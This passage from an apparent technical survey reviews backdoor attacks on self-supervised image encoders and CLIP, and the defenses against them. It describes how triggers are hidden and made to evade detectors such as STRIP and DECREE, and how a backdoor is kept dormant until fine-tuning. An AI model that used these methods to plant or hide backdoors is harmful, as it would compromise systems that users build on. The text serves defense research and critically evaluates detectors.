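On a single line, one sorts both sets and averages the gaps between values of the same rank. Suppose four clean images have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and four triggered images are all at 5. The gaps are 5, 4, 3 and 2, which average 3.5. Moving the triggered images to 1.5, the middle of the clean ones, lowers the average to 1. The average reaches 0 only when the triggered values are also spread out in the same way as the clean ones.

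Training could also close the gap by changing the features of clean images, which would damage the encoder for ordinary use. DRUPE therefore adds a constraint that keeps the clean distribution as tight as before. The triggered images cannot be spread across the whole clean distribution, because a classifier still has to label them all as the target class. DRUPE instead uses the few reference images to estimate the region that the target class occupies, and spreads the triggered images across that region.

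DRUPE reduced the distance between triggered and clean features to about a tenth of that in earlier attacks, and the similarity among triggered images to about a third. Tao and colleagues report comparable success rates and clean accuracy. But in Chen, Yin and colleagues' test on faces, clean accuracy was 65.6% for DRUPE and 76.3% for an unaltered encoder.

### Triggers that differ from image to image

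DRUPE hides the features, but its trigger is still a fixed pattern that a defender might reconstruct. *GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) replaces the patch with a message hidden inside the image, a technique called steganography. A separate network encodes a string chosen by the attacker into each image as faint noise that varies with the image. The attacker then fine-tunes the encoder to map all images containing the string to the features of a reference image, much as BadEncoder does with a patch.

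The success rate was 96.6% for an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier trained on STL-10. Later papers report lower figures. *DSBA* (March 2026) reports 80.2% for GhostEncoder with the same two datasets, and only 35.8% when the downstream task was recognizing house numbers.

DSBA trains the encoder together with a generator network, which produces a different faint perturbation for each image as the trigger. Only the generator is trained for the first half of training, and after that training alternates between the two. One loss term serves the same purpose as DRUPE's, matching the mean, variance and overall distribution of triggered features to those of clean ones.

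Across nine pairs of pretraining and downstream datasets, DSBA's success rate ranged from 93.1% to 99.7%, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. Removing the distribution term lowered the success rate only from 99.7% to 99.5%, which supports Tao and colleagues' claim that an attacker loses little by hiding the features. The attack took about ten hours on a single data-center GPU, twice as long as BadEncoder.

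FIDA, published in August 2026, uses changes to a face as triggers, such as thicker eyebrows, red lips, glasses or a beard. Software finds the landmarks of each face and fits the change to them. Chen, Yin and colleagues also add a fourth loss term to BadEncoder's three:

$$L_3 = \mathbb{E}\big[s(f'(T(x)+\Delta),\, f'(T(x)))\big],$$

where Δ is random noise. Minimizing it makes the features of a triggered face change sharply when someone adds noise to the image. The purpose is to defeat filters like STRIP, which treat a prediction that stays the same under disturbance as a sign of a trigger.

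The fourth term has almost no effect on the basic attack. With the eyebrow trigger and a race classifier, the success rate was 99.7% without it and 99.8% with it. Chen, Yin and colleagues compared four attacks in this setting:

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.3% | – |
| BadEncoder | 74.3% | 92.6% |
| DRUPE | 65.6% | 97.1% |
| GhostEncoder | 76.5% | 61.8% |
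| FIDA | 76.9% | 99.8% |

FIDA's success rate was lower with the beard trigger (81.9%), BYOL (87.7%) and MoCo v2 (80.0%), and strong blur or JPEG compression reduced it substantially. Scattered pixel noise reduced it much less, which is surprising because the encoder was trained to react to noise. The instability may be limited to the kind of noise used in training. A more practical problem for the attacker is that people who naturally have thick eyebrows or wear glasses could set off the backdoor by accident. Chen, Yin and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

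The DSBA and FIDA attacks give the intended answer only if the victim's task includes the class that the reference images belong to. Both papers understate this requirement by describing an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's task.

### When the victim fine-tunes the whole encoder

The BadEncoder and FIDA experiments keep the encoder fixed and train a classifier on its features. The DSBA experiments do not test full fine-tuning either. DRUPE and GhostEncoder also target classifiers built on top of the encoder. Fine-tuning all the weights changes the features and may erase the link between trigger and class.

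Evidence from other attacks is mixed. Li and colleagues' color ripple mostly survived full fine-tuning, but Bansal and colleagues' patch backdoor in CLIP did not survive fine-tuning on labeled images. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites Latent Backdoor, a 2019 attack whose success rate dropped from 99% to 0% when the user retrained every layer.

Poison-then-Hide, published in November 2026, describes a backdoor meant to be inactive in the released model and to appear only after the victim fine-tunes the model on clean data.

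The attacker simulates the victim by fine-tuning ten copies of the clean model on data similar to the victim's. The attacker then optimizes a faint pattern, the trigger, so that the fine-tuned copies assign it to the target class but the original model does not. A trigger optimized on a single copy was unreliable, but one optimized on five copies worked nearly as well as one optimized on ten.

Next, the attacker trains the encoder on labeled images for the expected task, 5% of which carry the trigger and the target label. Extra terms keep the model close to the original. In the last stage, the attacker suppresses the backdoor by adding a penalty for each triggered image,

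$$\max\big(0,\; 2 + z_t - \max_{k\neq t} z_k\big),$$

where *z*ₖ is the model's score for class *k* and *t* is the target class. If the target class scores 5 and the best other class scores 4, the penalty is 3. It disappears once the target's score is at least 2 below the best alternative.

Jin and colleagues tested the attack on RESISC, a set of satellite and aerial images in 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the target. The victim fine-tuned the whole model on clean images that the attacker had not used. The table compares the attack's success rates with those of three earlier attacks.

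| Attack | ResNet-50, as released | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | CLIP, as released | CLIP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning-Activated Backdoor | 97.3% | 22.4% | 99.96% | 2.0% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 7.0% | 12.3% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Latent Backdoor | 1.3% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01% | 87.1% | 6.1% | 60.4% |

The low figures before fine-tuning are weaker evidence of concealment than they appear, because the released ResNet-50 also did poorly on clean RESISC images. Its accuracy on them was 2.1%, about chance for 45 classes, although it had reached 92.2% before the hiding stage. Fine-tuning restored both the backdoor and the model's ability to do the task.

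This fits Jin and colleagues' explanation of why the attack survives. They argue that learning the real task alongside the backdoor makes both rely on the same features, so clean fine-tuning reinforces those features. When they stopped the poisoning stage at different points, models that were better at the real task tended to have higher attack success rates after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. They acknowledge that their theory does not explain how fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor.

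Like other optimized triggers, this one might also fool a model without a backdoor. The main results do not include a control in which the victim fine-tunes a clean encoder, but another experiment suggests that the trigger alone is not enough. The success rate fell from 99.7% to 0% when the victim's data included clean, correctly labeled versions of all the images from other classes that the attacker had poisoned. If the trigger could fool any fine-tuned model, it should have kept working.

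The attacker has to predict the victim's task fairly closely. An attacker who prepared the model with RESISC images still succeeded against a ResNet-50 that the victim fine-tuned on a different aerial dataset. The success rate was 87.5%, counting only images from other classes whose prediction changed to "parking lot". But a backdoor prepared on photographs of house numbers did not carry over to the handwritten digits in MNIST. By the same measure, its success rate was 45.2% when the victim fine-tuned on house numbers and 0.04% on MNIST, even though the MNIST model was 99.4% accurate.

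Fine-tuning only a few weights does not necessarily prevent the backdoor from activating. In a single run with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the success rate on house numbers was 55% with 2.5% of the parameters trained, about the same as after full fine-tuning.

### Compared with poisoning the data

Editing the weights gives an attacker far more control than poisoning the data. A data poisoner has no say in the training and must guess which triggers will work. When Li and colleagues poisoned SimCLR's CIFAR-10 data in their work on CTRL, a ten-pixel patch was too strong. BadEncoder used a patch of the same size on a SimCLR encoder trained on the same dataset and succeeded 99.7% of the time on STL-10. It directly specifies which features the encoder should produce for triggered images, so the trigger does not have to compete with the pictured object during pretraining. The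 attacker can also test the altered encoder before releasing it and start again if the result is poor.

Jia and colleagues note that their attack affects only people who get an encoder from an untrusted source. Someone who downloads CLIP from OpenAI and verifies the file avoids copies altered by outsiders, but would still receive any backdoor the original picked up from poisoned web data during training.

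## Finding poisoned samples in pretraining data

To find poisoned samples, a defender usually trains a first encoder on the suspect data, uses its losses or features to pick out suspicious samples, removes them and trains again. Many defenses for supervised classifiers work this way, but the signs they look for are weak or missing in an encoder trained without labels.

### Supervised filters on unlabeled data

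In their 2023 comparison of supervised and contrastive backdoors, Li and colleagues tested three such filters on CIFAR-10. They added CTRL's color ripple to 1% of the images and used SimCLR as the contrastive method.

Anti-Backdoor Learning sets aside the images whose loss falls fastest. When it set aside 1% of the images, these included 92.8% of the poisoned ones in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive training, little better than a random choice. Setting aside 20% caught 63.6% of the poisoned images in contrastive training, about three times what a random choice would catch, which suggests that the loss still carries some information about which images are poisoned. But the defender would lose a fifth of the dataset and still train on about 180 of the 500 poisoned images.

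SCAn looks for classes whose samples fit two centers better than one. With a ripple trigger and a false positive rate (the share of clean samples flagged) of 0.5%, it flagged 63.0% of poisoned samples in the supervised case and 28.0% in the contrastive case. Allowing more false positives did not improve detection in the contrastive case. The gap was smaller with a patch trigger. At a false positive rate of 2%, SCAn flagged 85.5% and 76.7% of poisoned samples, respectively.

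Activation clustering needs labels, so Li and colleagues supplied the true ones. The method should give the target class the highest score for splitting into two groups, but other classes scored higher, so it failed to identify the target class or the poisoned images in it. Li and colleagues attribute the failures of SCAn and activation clustering to the mixing of poisoned and clean features.

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, adapted five supervised filters to work without labels, for example by treating the whole dataset as one class. None found more than 26% of the poisoned images on average across three attacks on SimCLR. The best filter, Beatrix, examines correlations between features. It found 73.4% of the images with CTRL's ripple, and removing the images it flagged cut the attack success rate from 81.4% to 16.8%. It found less than 3% of the poisoned images against two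 patch attacks, but those attacks had little effect on the encoder anyway.

### Searching for a patch

*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi et al., 2023) introduced PatchSearch, which looks for the trigger itself. A trigger patch covers only about 5% of an image but strongly affects the image's features, so pasting it onto other images should change their features too.

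PatchSearch first sorts the training images by their features into 1,000 clusters, which take the place of classes. It then uses a technique called Grad-CAM to find the area of a given image that most influenced the image's cluster assignment. It cuts a 60×60-pixel square from that area, pastes it onto 1,000 other images, and counts how many of them move to the first image's cluster. A square containing a trigger should move many more images than a square from an ordinary photograph.

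Testing every image this way would be slow, so PatchSearch tests two images per cluster, drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats. The first round tests 2,000 images, the second 1,500, and the whole search about 8,000 of the 127,000 images in ImageNet-100. PatchSearch then uses the 20 highest-scoring squares as examples to train a small classifier that recognizes the trigger, and runs this classifier on the whole dataset.

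At poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, PatchSearch found 98% to 99% of the poisoned images. About half of the images it removed were clean, but these made up less than 1% of all clean images. For BYOL, the attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 0.7% after retraining, close to the 0.5% of an encoder trained without poisoned images, while clean accuracy barely changed.

The search works only if the encoder used for it has learned the backdoor well. A small network trained with MoCo v2 had not learned it well, so Tejankar and colleagues searched with a more vulnerable model, a vision transformer trained with MoCo v3. They then trained MoCo v2 on the cleaned data. A defender can likewise search with one encoder and release another.

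A defender also doesn't know in advance whether a dataset is poisoned. On a clean dataset, PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images, or 5%, with a small loss of accuracy. PatchSearch's main limitation is that it assumes the trigger is a patch smaller than the pictured object. CTRL's trigger is a ripple that covers the whole image, so no small square contains the trigger and little else.

### Comparing with known clean images

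ASSET makes no assumption about the trigger's shape, but it needs a set of images known to be clean. Pan and colleagues used 1,000 unlabeled images. The defender trains a separate network, the detector, by alternating between two steps. One step lowers a loss on the known clean images, and the other raises the same loss on the suspect dataset. For clean images in the suspect dataset, the two steps roughly cancel out. Poisoned images have no counterpart among the known clean ones, so their loss stays high.

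The loss is the variance of the detector's *k* outputs,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2,$$

where the bar marks their average. Outputs of 2, 2 and 2 give a loss of 0, while outputs of 6, 0 and 0 give a loss of 8.

At low poisoning rates, almost every image in a batch is clean, so the second step of this scheme mostly raises the loss on clean images. To avoid this, Pan and colleagues add a small network that first selects suspicious images. They train it to output 0 for known clean images and 1 for images from the suspect dataset. Clean images occur in both groups, so their outputs stay between the two values, and only images unlike the known clean ones get outputs close to 1. The second step then uses only those images.

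On CIFAR-10, ASSET found between 91.3% and 98.2% of the poisoned images and flagged at most 0.73% of the clean ones. The tests used two patch triggers and CTRL's ripple trigger, with SimCLR, MoCo v3, BYOL and a masked autoencoder. With SimCLR, filtering and retraining cut the ripple trigger's attack success rate from 81.4% to 2.5%.

ASSET also found at least 97% of the poisoned images in the masked autoencoder's training data, although the patch attacks had almost no effect on that model. It apparently detects that poisoned images differ from the known clean ones, whether or not the encoder has learned a backdoor. In these experiments, the known clean images came from the CIFAR-10 test set, which closely matches the training set. But a thousand clean images cannot represent everything in a web collection, so ASSET might flag rare but harmless images there.

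Pan and colleagues tested defense-aware attackers only in supervised learning. Adding noise fitted to the detector cut its true positive rate for *Narcissus* from 92% to 36%. The noise also lowered the attack's success rate, measured without any filtering, from 99.7% to 25.3%.

### Searching for dense clusters

Density clustering needs neither a patch-shaped trigger nor clean data. It relies on triggered images being packed closely together, as Li and colleagues observed. On a scale where the average distance between two triggered images was 0, the average distance between two images in the same clean class was at least 0.56 for every class.

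Li and colleagues used DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that builds clusters from points with a minimum number of neighbors within a set distance. They set the distance to 0.3, tried minimums of 30 and 100, and removed the densest clusters. With a minimum of 30 and 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000, DBSCAN found 96.6% of the poisoned images but also flagged 10.2% of the clean ones. The table gives their percentages as numbers of images.

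| Poisoned images | Minimum neighbors | Poisoned images missed | Clean images removed | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 17 | about 5,000 | 13.3% |
| 500 | 100 | about 100 | about 200 | 43.8% |
| 2,500 | 30 | 30 | about 4,700 | 19.9% |
| 2,500 | 100 | 55 | about 200 | 59.8% |

The stricter setting keeps nearly all the clean images but leaves enough poison for the attack to work. In the last row, DBSCAN found 97.8% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 59.8% of the time with the remaining 55 images. The success rate was lower in the second row, where the filter missed 100 images, so the number missed doesn't fully explain the outcome. A high true positive rate is not enough to show that a filter works. The defender has to retrain the model and measure the attack's success rate, which is possible in an experiment but not when the trigger is unknown.

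On this evidence, the looser setting is the better choice. With 500 poisoned images, it removed about 5,000 clean ones, and the retrained model had 80.1% clean accuracy, compared with 81.8% under the stricter setting.

OPTICS, an algorithm related to DBSCAN but less dependent on its settings, found all but two of the poisoned images (99.6%) at a 1% poisoning rate, with no false positives. It took 1.5 hours, compared with about 10 seconds for DBSCAN. That is acceptable for 50,000 images, but in the worst case the running time of OPTICS grows with the square of the number of images, so 3 million images would take about 225 days.

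In *DIFT* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues look for poisoned images during training, using a faster, approximate search for neighbors. After each pass through the data, they pick out the images whose *k*th nearest neighbor is closest. Some clean images are tightly packed too, so the method compares the candidates with ten clean, labeled examples of each class. A clean image should be close to the examples of some class, whereas the poisoned images turned out to be far from all of them. The method keeps the candidates it selects repeatedly. Because these steps miss many poisoned images, it then marks other images with similar features.

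This check seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that poisoned images mix with the target class. Both could be true if the poisoned images form a tight group near the edge of that class. They would then be neighbors of some of its images but farther from typical examples than the most tightly packed clean images are. Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that poisoned images cluster, but the measurements are better evidence because the proof gives only an upper limit on the distances between poisoned images, and this limit grows with the number of training steps.

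Once DIFT has marked the poisoned images, it fine-tunes the encoder to push them apart and continues training on the rest. Against CTRL on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, this cut the attack success rate from 99.0% to 2.0%, while DBSCAN followed by retraining left it at 47.4%. Across three datasets and three pretraining methods, the attack success rate was at most 5.3% with DIFT and at least 37.1% with DBSCAN. The comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the filter, because DIFT also fine-tunes the encoder. Without that step, the attack success rate in the first test was 86.4%, presumably because the encoder had already learned the backdoor before the poisoned images were identified.

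### Searching for isolated images in CLIP data

For image-caption data, the most successful filter looks for sparse neighborhoods rather than dense ones. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoned images in CLIP have sparser neighborhoods than clean ones.

They train CLIP on the suspect data and compare each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs, counting both images and captions as possible neighbors. The simplest score is *d*ₖ, the distance to the *k*th nearest neighbor, with *k* = 16. Another score, the simplified local outlier factor, compares this distance with those of the neighbors themselves:

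$$\mathrm{SLOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}.$$

If an image is at a distance of 0.9 from its 16th-nearest neighbor, and each of its neighbors is at a distance of 0.6 from its own 16th-nearest neighbor, the image's score is 1.5. An image in a region of even density scores about 1.

Huang and colleagues poisoned 0.01% of the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs they could still download, using a patch and false captions. A SLOF threshold that caught 95% of the poisoned images also flagged 0.25% of the clean ones. Filtering at that threshold would discard about 5,750 clean pairs to remove about 220 poisoned ones, a trivial loss in a dataset of this size. When the poisoned images had truthful captions, catching 95% of them meant flagging 11.2% of the clean images. Anti-Backdoor Learning did worse than chance on the patch attack.

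Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four data-center GPUs. But the defender has to train CLIP on the suspect data before scoring it, which took about 100 GPU-hours, and train it again after removing the flagged samples.

Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on a refined version of SLOF and retrained. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and zero-shot accuracy fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. Most other triggers then succeeded less than 1% of the time, but a photo filter still succeeded 9.6% of the time, and a combination of three triggers with different target classes succeeded 15% of the time. SafeCLIP, which separates safe from risky pairs during training, also stopped the patch attack in these tests, but a faint overlaid picture still succeeded 53.6% of the time.

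The filter was less accurate with a vision transformer. Even at ten times the poisoning rate, catching 95% of the patched images with SLOF meant flagging 23% of the clean ones. As with PatchSearch, the defender can filter with one kind of encoder and then train another kind.

The search also found nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake that nobody had planted. They all have the same caption and occur 798 times in the original dataset. Huang and colleagues used trigger inversion to produce a cake-like pattern that made their own CLIP model match 92.4% of test images to the cake caption and made a publicly released model match 98.9%. They call this an unintentional backdoor. As a control, they searched for a "great white shark" pattern, which reached only 45.4% and 13.1% in two attempts. The comparison isn't fair, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake and the shark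 searches started from random noise. The repeated pictures may well have created a backdoor, but a model could also match a pasted picture of a cake to a cake caption because it recognizes cakes.

### Dense or sparse?

Li and colleagues' filter removes images with dense neighborhoods, while Huang and colleagues' removes images with sparse ones. Both filters can be consistent with the same arrangement of poisoned images. Huang and colleagues also describe these images as "tightly clustered and far away from other clean data", and such a group can look dense or sparse depending on how many of its members are in the sample and how many neighbors the filter counts.

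Suppose 500 poisoned images form a tight, isolated cluster in a dataset of 50,000. In the full dataset, a poisoned image's 30 nearest neighbors are all poisoned and very close, so its neighborhood looks dense. A random batch of 2,048 images contains only about 20 poisoned ones, so the 64th nearest neighbor in the batch must be a clean image outside the cluster, and the neighborhood looks sparse.

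This explains the main CLIP result, since at a poisoning rate of 0.01% a batch contains only 0.2 poisoned images on average. But Huang and colleagues also tried higher rates. The table shows the probability that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one, with 50% being chance.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images per batch | *k* | Distance to *k*th neighbor | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 16 | 99.75% | 99.86% |
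| 1% | 20 | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 102 | 16 | 100% | 99.87% |
| 10% | 205 | 16 | 95.39% | 63.00% |
| 10% | 205 | 256 | 100% | 99.99% |

The last two rows fit the explanation. With 205 poisoned images in a batch, a poisoned image's 16 nearest neighbors can all be poisoned, but its 256 nearest cannot. The rows for 1% and 5% do not fit, because a poisoned image there also has at least 16 other poisoned images in its batch, yet its 16th neighbor is farther away than a clean image's. In CLIP, poisoned images therefore seem to be farther from one another than clean images are from their neighbors.

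Captions might be the reason. CLIP training pulls each poisoned image toward its own caption and away from the captions of the other poisoned pairs in the batch, which could spread the images out. The attack with truthful captions doesn't settle this, because its poisoning rate of 0.07% puts only one or two poisoned images in a batch. The two groups also used different datasets and encoders. Applying one filter to the same poisoned images with and without captions would test this directly.

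A filter should assume that poisoned images have unusual neighborhoods, but not that those neighborhoods are always denser or always sparser. Huang and colleagues also tried another neighborhood measure, local intrinsic dimensionality. It ranked poisoned images above clean ones 99.3% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, but only 0.3% of the time at 1%. At the higher rate it still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in reverse, so a filter that removed the highest-scoring images would have discarded clean images and kept the poisoned ones. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate should therefore check both ends of the ranking at several neighborhood sizes.

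An attacker might also try to make the neighborhoods of poisoned images in feature space look ordinary. Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls the training and penalizes high SLOF scores, and their filter still found the poisoned images. They suggest this is because the attacker can't fit the features to every random batch at once. For encoders trained on images alone, the larger gap is in testing against Noisy Alignment, the composite attack from 2025. PatchSearch, ASSET and Li and colleagues' density clustering are older than that attack, and Zhu and colleagues tested DIFT against the patch attack, CTRL and CorruptEncoder instead.

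## Testing encoders and inputs for a backdoor, and removing it

Someone who downloads an encoder usually has no training data to filter. They can examine only the encoder and the inputs it receives in use, with the help of any clean images they can collect. The simplest approach is to train a downstream classifier on the encoder and apply tests developed for supervised models. These tests mostly fail on poisoned encoders. Detectors designed for encoders do better, but each misses some attacks.

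### Tests that need a list of classes

Neural Cleanse compares the smallest triggers it can find for the different classes, using an anomaly index. If *x*ᵢ is the size of the trigger for class *i*, the index is

$$A_i = \frac{|x_i - \mathrm{median}(x)|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{median}_j\,|x_j - \mathrm{median}(x)|},$$

and a small trigger with an index above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor. Suppose the triggers for five classes cover 30, 90, 100, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 100 and the median distance from it is 10, so the 30-pixel trigger has an index of 70/14.8, or 4.7. If that class had needed 75 pixels instead of 30, its index would be 1.7 and the model would pass.

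Li and colleagues applied the test to CIFAR-10 classifiers in 2023, with these average scores for the target class:

| Trigger | Supervised training | SimCLR encoder with a downstream classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4.57 | 1.09 |
| Color ripple | 1.47 | 0.72 |

Only the patch trigger in the supervised model scores above Neural Cleanse's detection threshold. Contrastive training lowers the score for both triggers, but the ripple trigger goes undetected even in a supervised model. This is because Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger that covers few pixels, and a ripple changes every pixel slightly.

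Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *SSL-Cleanse*, got a slightly better result for the patch attack, with an index of 2.05 when they trained both the encoder and the downstream classifier on CIFAR-10. With the same encoder, the index fell to 1.42 when the downstream task was STL-10 and 1.68 when it was traffic signs. An index of 2.05 is a narrow pass, since Li and colleagues report a spread of 0.49 around their average of 1.09.

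Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, found that the downstream task matters just as much when the attacker edits the weights. They used BadEncoder with a picture of the house number "1" as the target. Neural Cleanse's index was 2.18 for a house-number classifier, 1.23 for STL-10 and 1.49 for traffic signs. A defender using Neural Cleanse therefore has to guess a task that contains the attacker's target class. With CLIP, the defender could use written class descriptions instead of a trained classifier, but would still have to guess which classes to describe.

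STRIP, which blends a suspect image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same, did no better. Li and colleagues found that, at a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 1.1% of images with the ripple and 0.8% of those with the patch, about as many as random selection would. Contrastive training is only part of the reason, because in supervised training STRIP flagged 30.6% of patched images when the attacker had changed the labels but 2.4% after a clean-label attack.

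### Searching for one pattern that makes all images alike

BadEncoder makes the features of triggered images nearly identical. Feng and colleagues found that, in an encoder without a backdoor, adding the same trigger raised the average cosine similarity between images only from 0.22 to 0.29.

Their detector, DECREE, looks for this effect directly, so it needs no classes. It starts with a random pattern *t* and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 (keep the pixel) and 1 (replace it) at each position. It applies them to a batch of images,

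$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t,$$

and computes the average similarity between the features of all pairs. It then adjusts the pattern and the mask to make the mask as small as possible while keeping the average similarity above 0.99. If the final mask amounts to less than 10% of the image, DECREE reports a backdoor.

The recovered pattern is often smaller than the real trigger. A 10×10 white square covers 9.8% of a 32×32 image, but the patterns DECREE found in encoders with this trigger averaged 3.7%. Feng and colleagues think the encoder learns only part of the trigger. The patterns found for green and purple squares were closer to the threshold, at about 8%.

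In a test on 444 encoders trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or CLIP's image-caption pairs, DECREE missed 3 of the 333 backdoored encoders and flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. All three misses were CLIP models whose target was a set of captions containing the word "one". When the target is several captions, the features of triggered inputs gather around several points and are less alike.

DECREE worked as well with fifty unlabeled images as with a thousand, and it still separated clean from backdoored encoders when the images came from a different dataset. Scanning a CIFAR-10 encoder took 15 to 20 seconds, while training the downstream classifier that Neural Cleanse requires alone took more than an hour.

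The low error rates apply to strong attacks with patch triggers. For attacks with an image as the target, Feng and colleagues included only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. They also tested DECREE on three data poisoning attacks. It detected CorruptEncoder, for which it found a pattern covering about 8% of the image, but missed Saha and colleagues' patch attack and CTRL, for which the patterns it found covered about 23%. Feng and colleagues attribute the first miss to an attack success rate below 10% and the second to CTRL's trigger, which covers the whole image.

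Feng and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about DECREE and trains the encoder to keep triggered images apart. A strong enough penalty on similarity raised the pattern to 14% of the image, enough to evade detection, but it lowered the attack success rate from 99.7% to 69.9%. They concluded that it is difficult to evade DECREE without weakening the attack.

DRUPE, the distribution-preserving attack, is a counterexample. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) reports that DECREE did not detect it, although the attack succeeded 96.3% of the time with a clean downstream training set. The simulated attacker pulled all triggered images toward one reference image while pushing them apart in every direction. DRUPE spreads them out only within the region of the target class, so the two aims conflict less.

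### Using clusters in place of classes

SSL-Cleanse keeps the class-by-class search of Neural Cleanse but replaces the classes with clusters of unlabeled images. It first has to decide how many clusters to use. For each candidate number, it groups the images by their features and computes the silhouette score of every image,

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where *a* is the average distance to other images in the same cluster and *b* the average distance to the nearest other cluster. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.8, the score is 0.5. The method plots the average score against the number of clusters and picks the point where the curve bends most. On ImageNet-100 this gave 20 clusters for 100 classes. Averaging the scores of neighboring candidates smoothed the curve and gave 100.

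For each cluster, SSL-Cleanse then searches for two triggers that each give images from other clusters the features of this one. One trigger covers as few pixels as possible, and the other keeps the total change to the image as small as possible. The second is meant to catch triggers like CTRL's ripple, which is faint but covers the whole image. If either trigger is unusually small compared with those of the other clusters, with an anomaly index above 2, SSL-Cleanse reports a backdoor.

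Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 600 clean and 600 backdoored encoders, trained with BYOL, SimCLR and MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. It classified 81.3% of the encoders correctly. It detected 69% of those with the patch backdoor and 81% of those with CTRL, and it wrongly flagged 12% of the clean ones.

These are the two poisoning attacks that DECREE missed, so the result is useful, but the false positives limit what a defender can conclude from an alarm. If 10 of 1,000 public encoders had backdoors, SSL-Cleanse would flag seven or eight of them at these rates, along with about 120 clean encoders. False positives were more common on ImageNet-100 (15%) than on CIFAR-10 (9%), perhaps because an accidental outlier is more likely among a hundred clusters than among ten.

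The method also needs more data than DECREE. The main tests used a set of unlabeled images equal to 10% of the training set. With 5%, accuracy against CTRL on BYOL encoders fell from 80% to 71% on CIFAR-10 and from 85% to 82% on ImageNet-100. The sample presumably must include the target class, because otherwise no cluster would represent it. Zheng and colleagues did not test encoders whose weights an attacker had edited, such as those from BadEncoder or DRUPE.

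### Reconstructing an image from its features

A defender can also check inputs one at a time. A backdoored encoder might give a triggered picture of a frog the features of a truck. If another network generates a picture from those features, the result should not look like the original frog.

Hou and colleagues built DeDe on this idea. They train a decoder to reconstruct each image from the suspect encoder's features and a few visible patches of the image, which supply details the features leave out. The decoder normally gets 10% of the image during training but only 1% during testing, so it has to rely more on the features. DeDe flags an image if the squared pixel difference between the image and its reconstruction is more than 1.5 times the training average.

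The training images can come from another dataset, and up to 1% of them can be poisoned. With 50,000 images, training took 71 minutes on one GPU.

In tests where half of the images had triggers, DeDe flagged 97.6% of DRUPE's triggered images and 2.4% of the clean ones. DRUPE hides the features of triggered images among those of clean images, but they still don't match the images they come from, and the attack cannot work without this mismatch.

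DeDe performed worse against CTRL, flagging 87.2% of triggered images and 12.8% of clean ones, even after Hou and colleagues changed the training. They showed the decoder more of each image and added features of random noise to fill the outlying regions where CTRL places triggered images. A defender who did not know the attack would have no reason to make these changes.

#### Using an image generator

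Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) argue in *DEFUSE* that the visible patches are a weakness because DeDe's decoder can copy from them and ignore the features. In a test on traffic signs with a small trigger, DeDe's reconstructions closely resembled the originals. DeDe ranked triggered images above clean ones only 82.4% of the time, although the attack succeeded 96% of the time.

DEFUSE reconstructs the image from the suspect encoder's features alone. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator that normally takes a text prompt, to take these features as the prompt instead. A linear layer turns the features into four prompt tokens. Training changes only this layer and most of the parts of the generator that respond to the prompt.

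The generator invents whatever details the features leave out, so a clean picture of a frog may come back as a different frog in a different pose. Comparing pixels would be misleading. DEFUSE instead passes both pictures through DINOv2, a public encoder, and compares the features:

$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\ \phi(G(f(x)))\big).$$

Here *f* is the suspect encoder, *G* is the generator, and φ is DINOv2. A low score suggests that the encoder's features represent something other than the image. Against BadEncoder, this score ranked triggered and clean images correctly 93.1% of the time, compared with 68.9% for squared pixel differences.

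Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on images from 900 ImageNet classes that they did not use for the attacks on image-only encoders. Adding up to 30,000 backdoored images (about 3.3%) to this set made little difference. The same generator ranked images correctly 90% to 98% of the time on chest X-rays, skin lesions and aerial photographs.

Chen and colleagues compared DEFUSE with DeDe on seven attacks. The table gives true and false positive rates, along with Hou and colleagues' original results for DeDe. Chen and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged images that have triggers. Their false positive rates are calculated from it by assuming that half of the test images had triggers. This assumption fits the precision of about 50% for detectors that did no better than chance.

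| Attack | DeDe, original test | DeDe, tested by Chen and colleagues | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch poisoning (Saha and colleagues) | – | 71% / 67% | 85% / 20% |
| CTRL | 87% / 13% | 96% / 94% | 76% / 23% |
| Bi-level optimization | – | 51% / 47% | 87% / 20% |
| BadEncoder | 93% / 7% | 69% / 44% | 93% / 17% |
| DRUPE | 98% / 2% | 38% / 13% | 80% / 14% |
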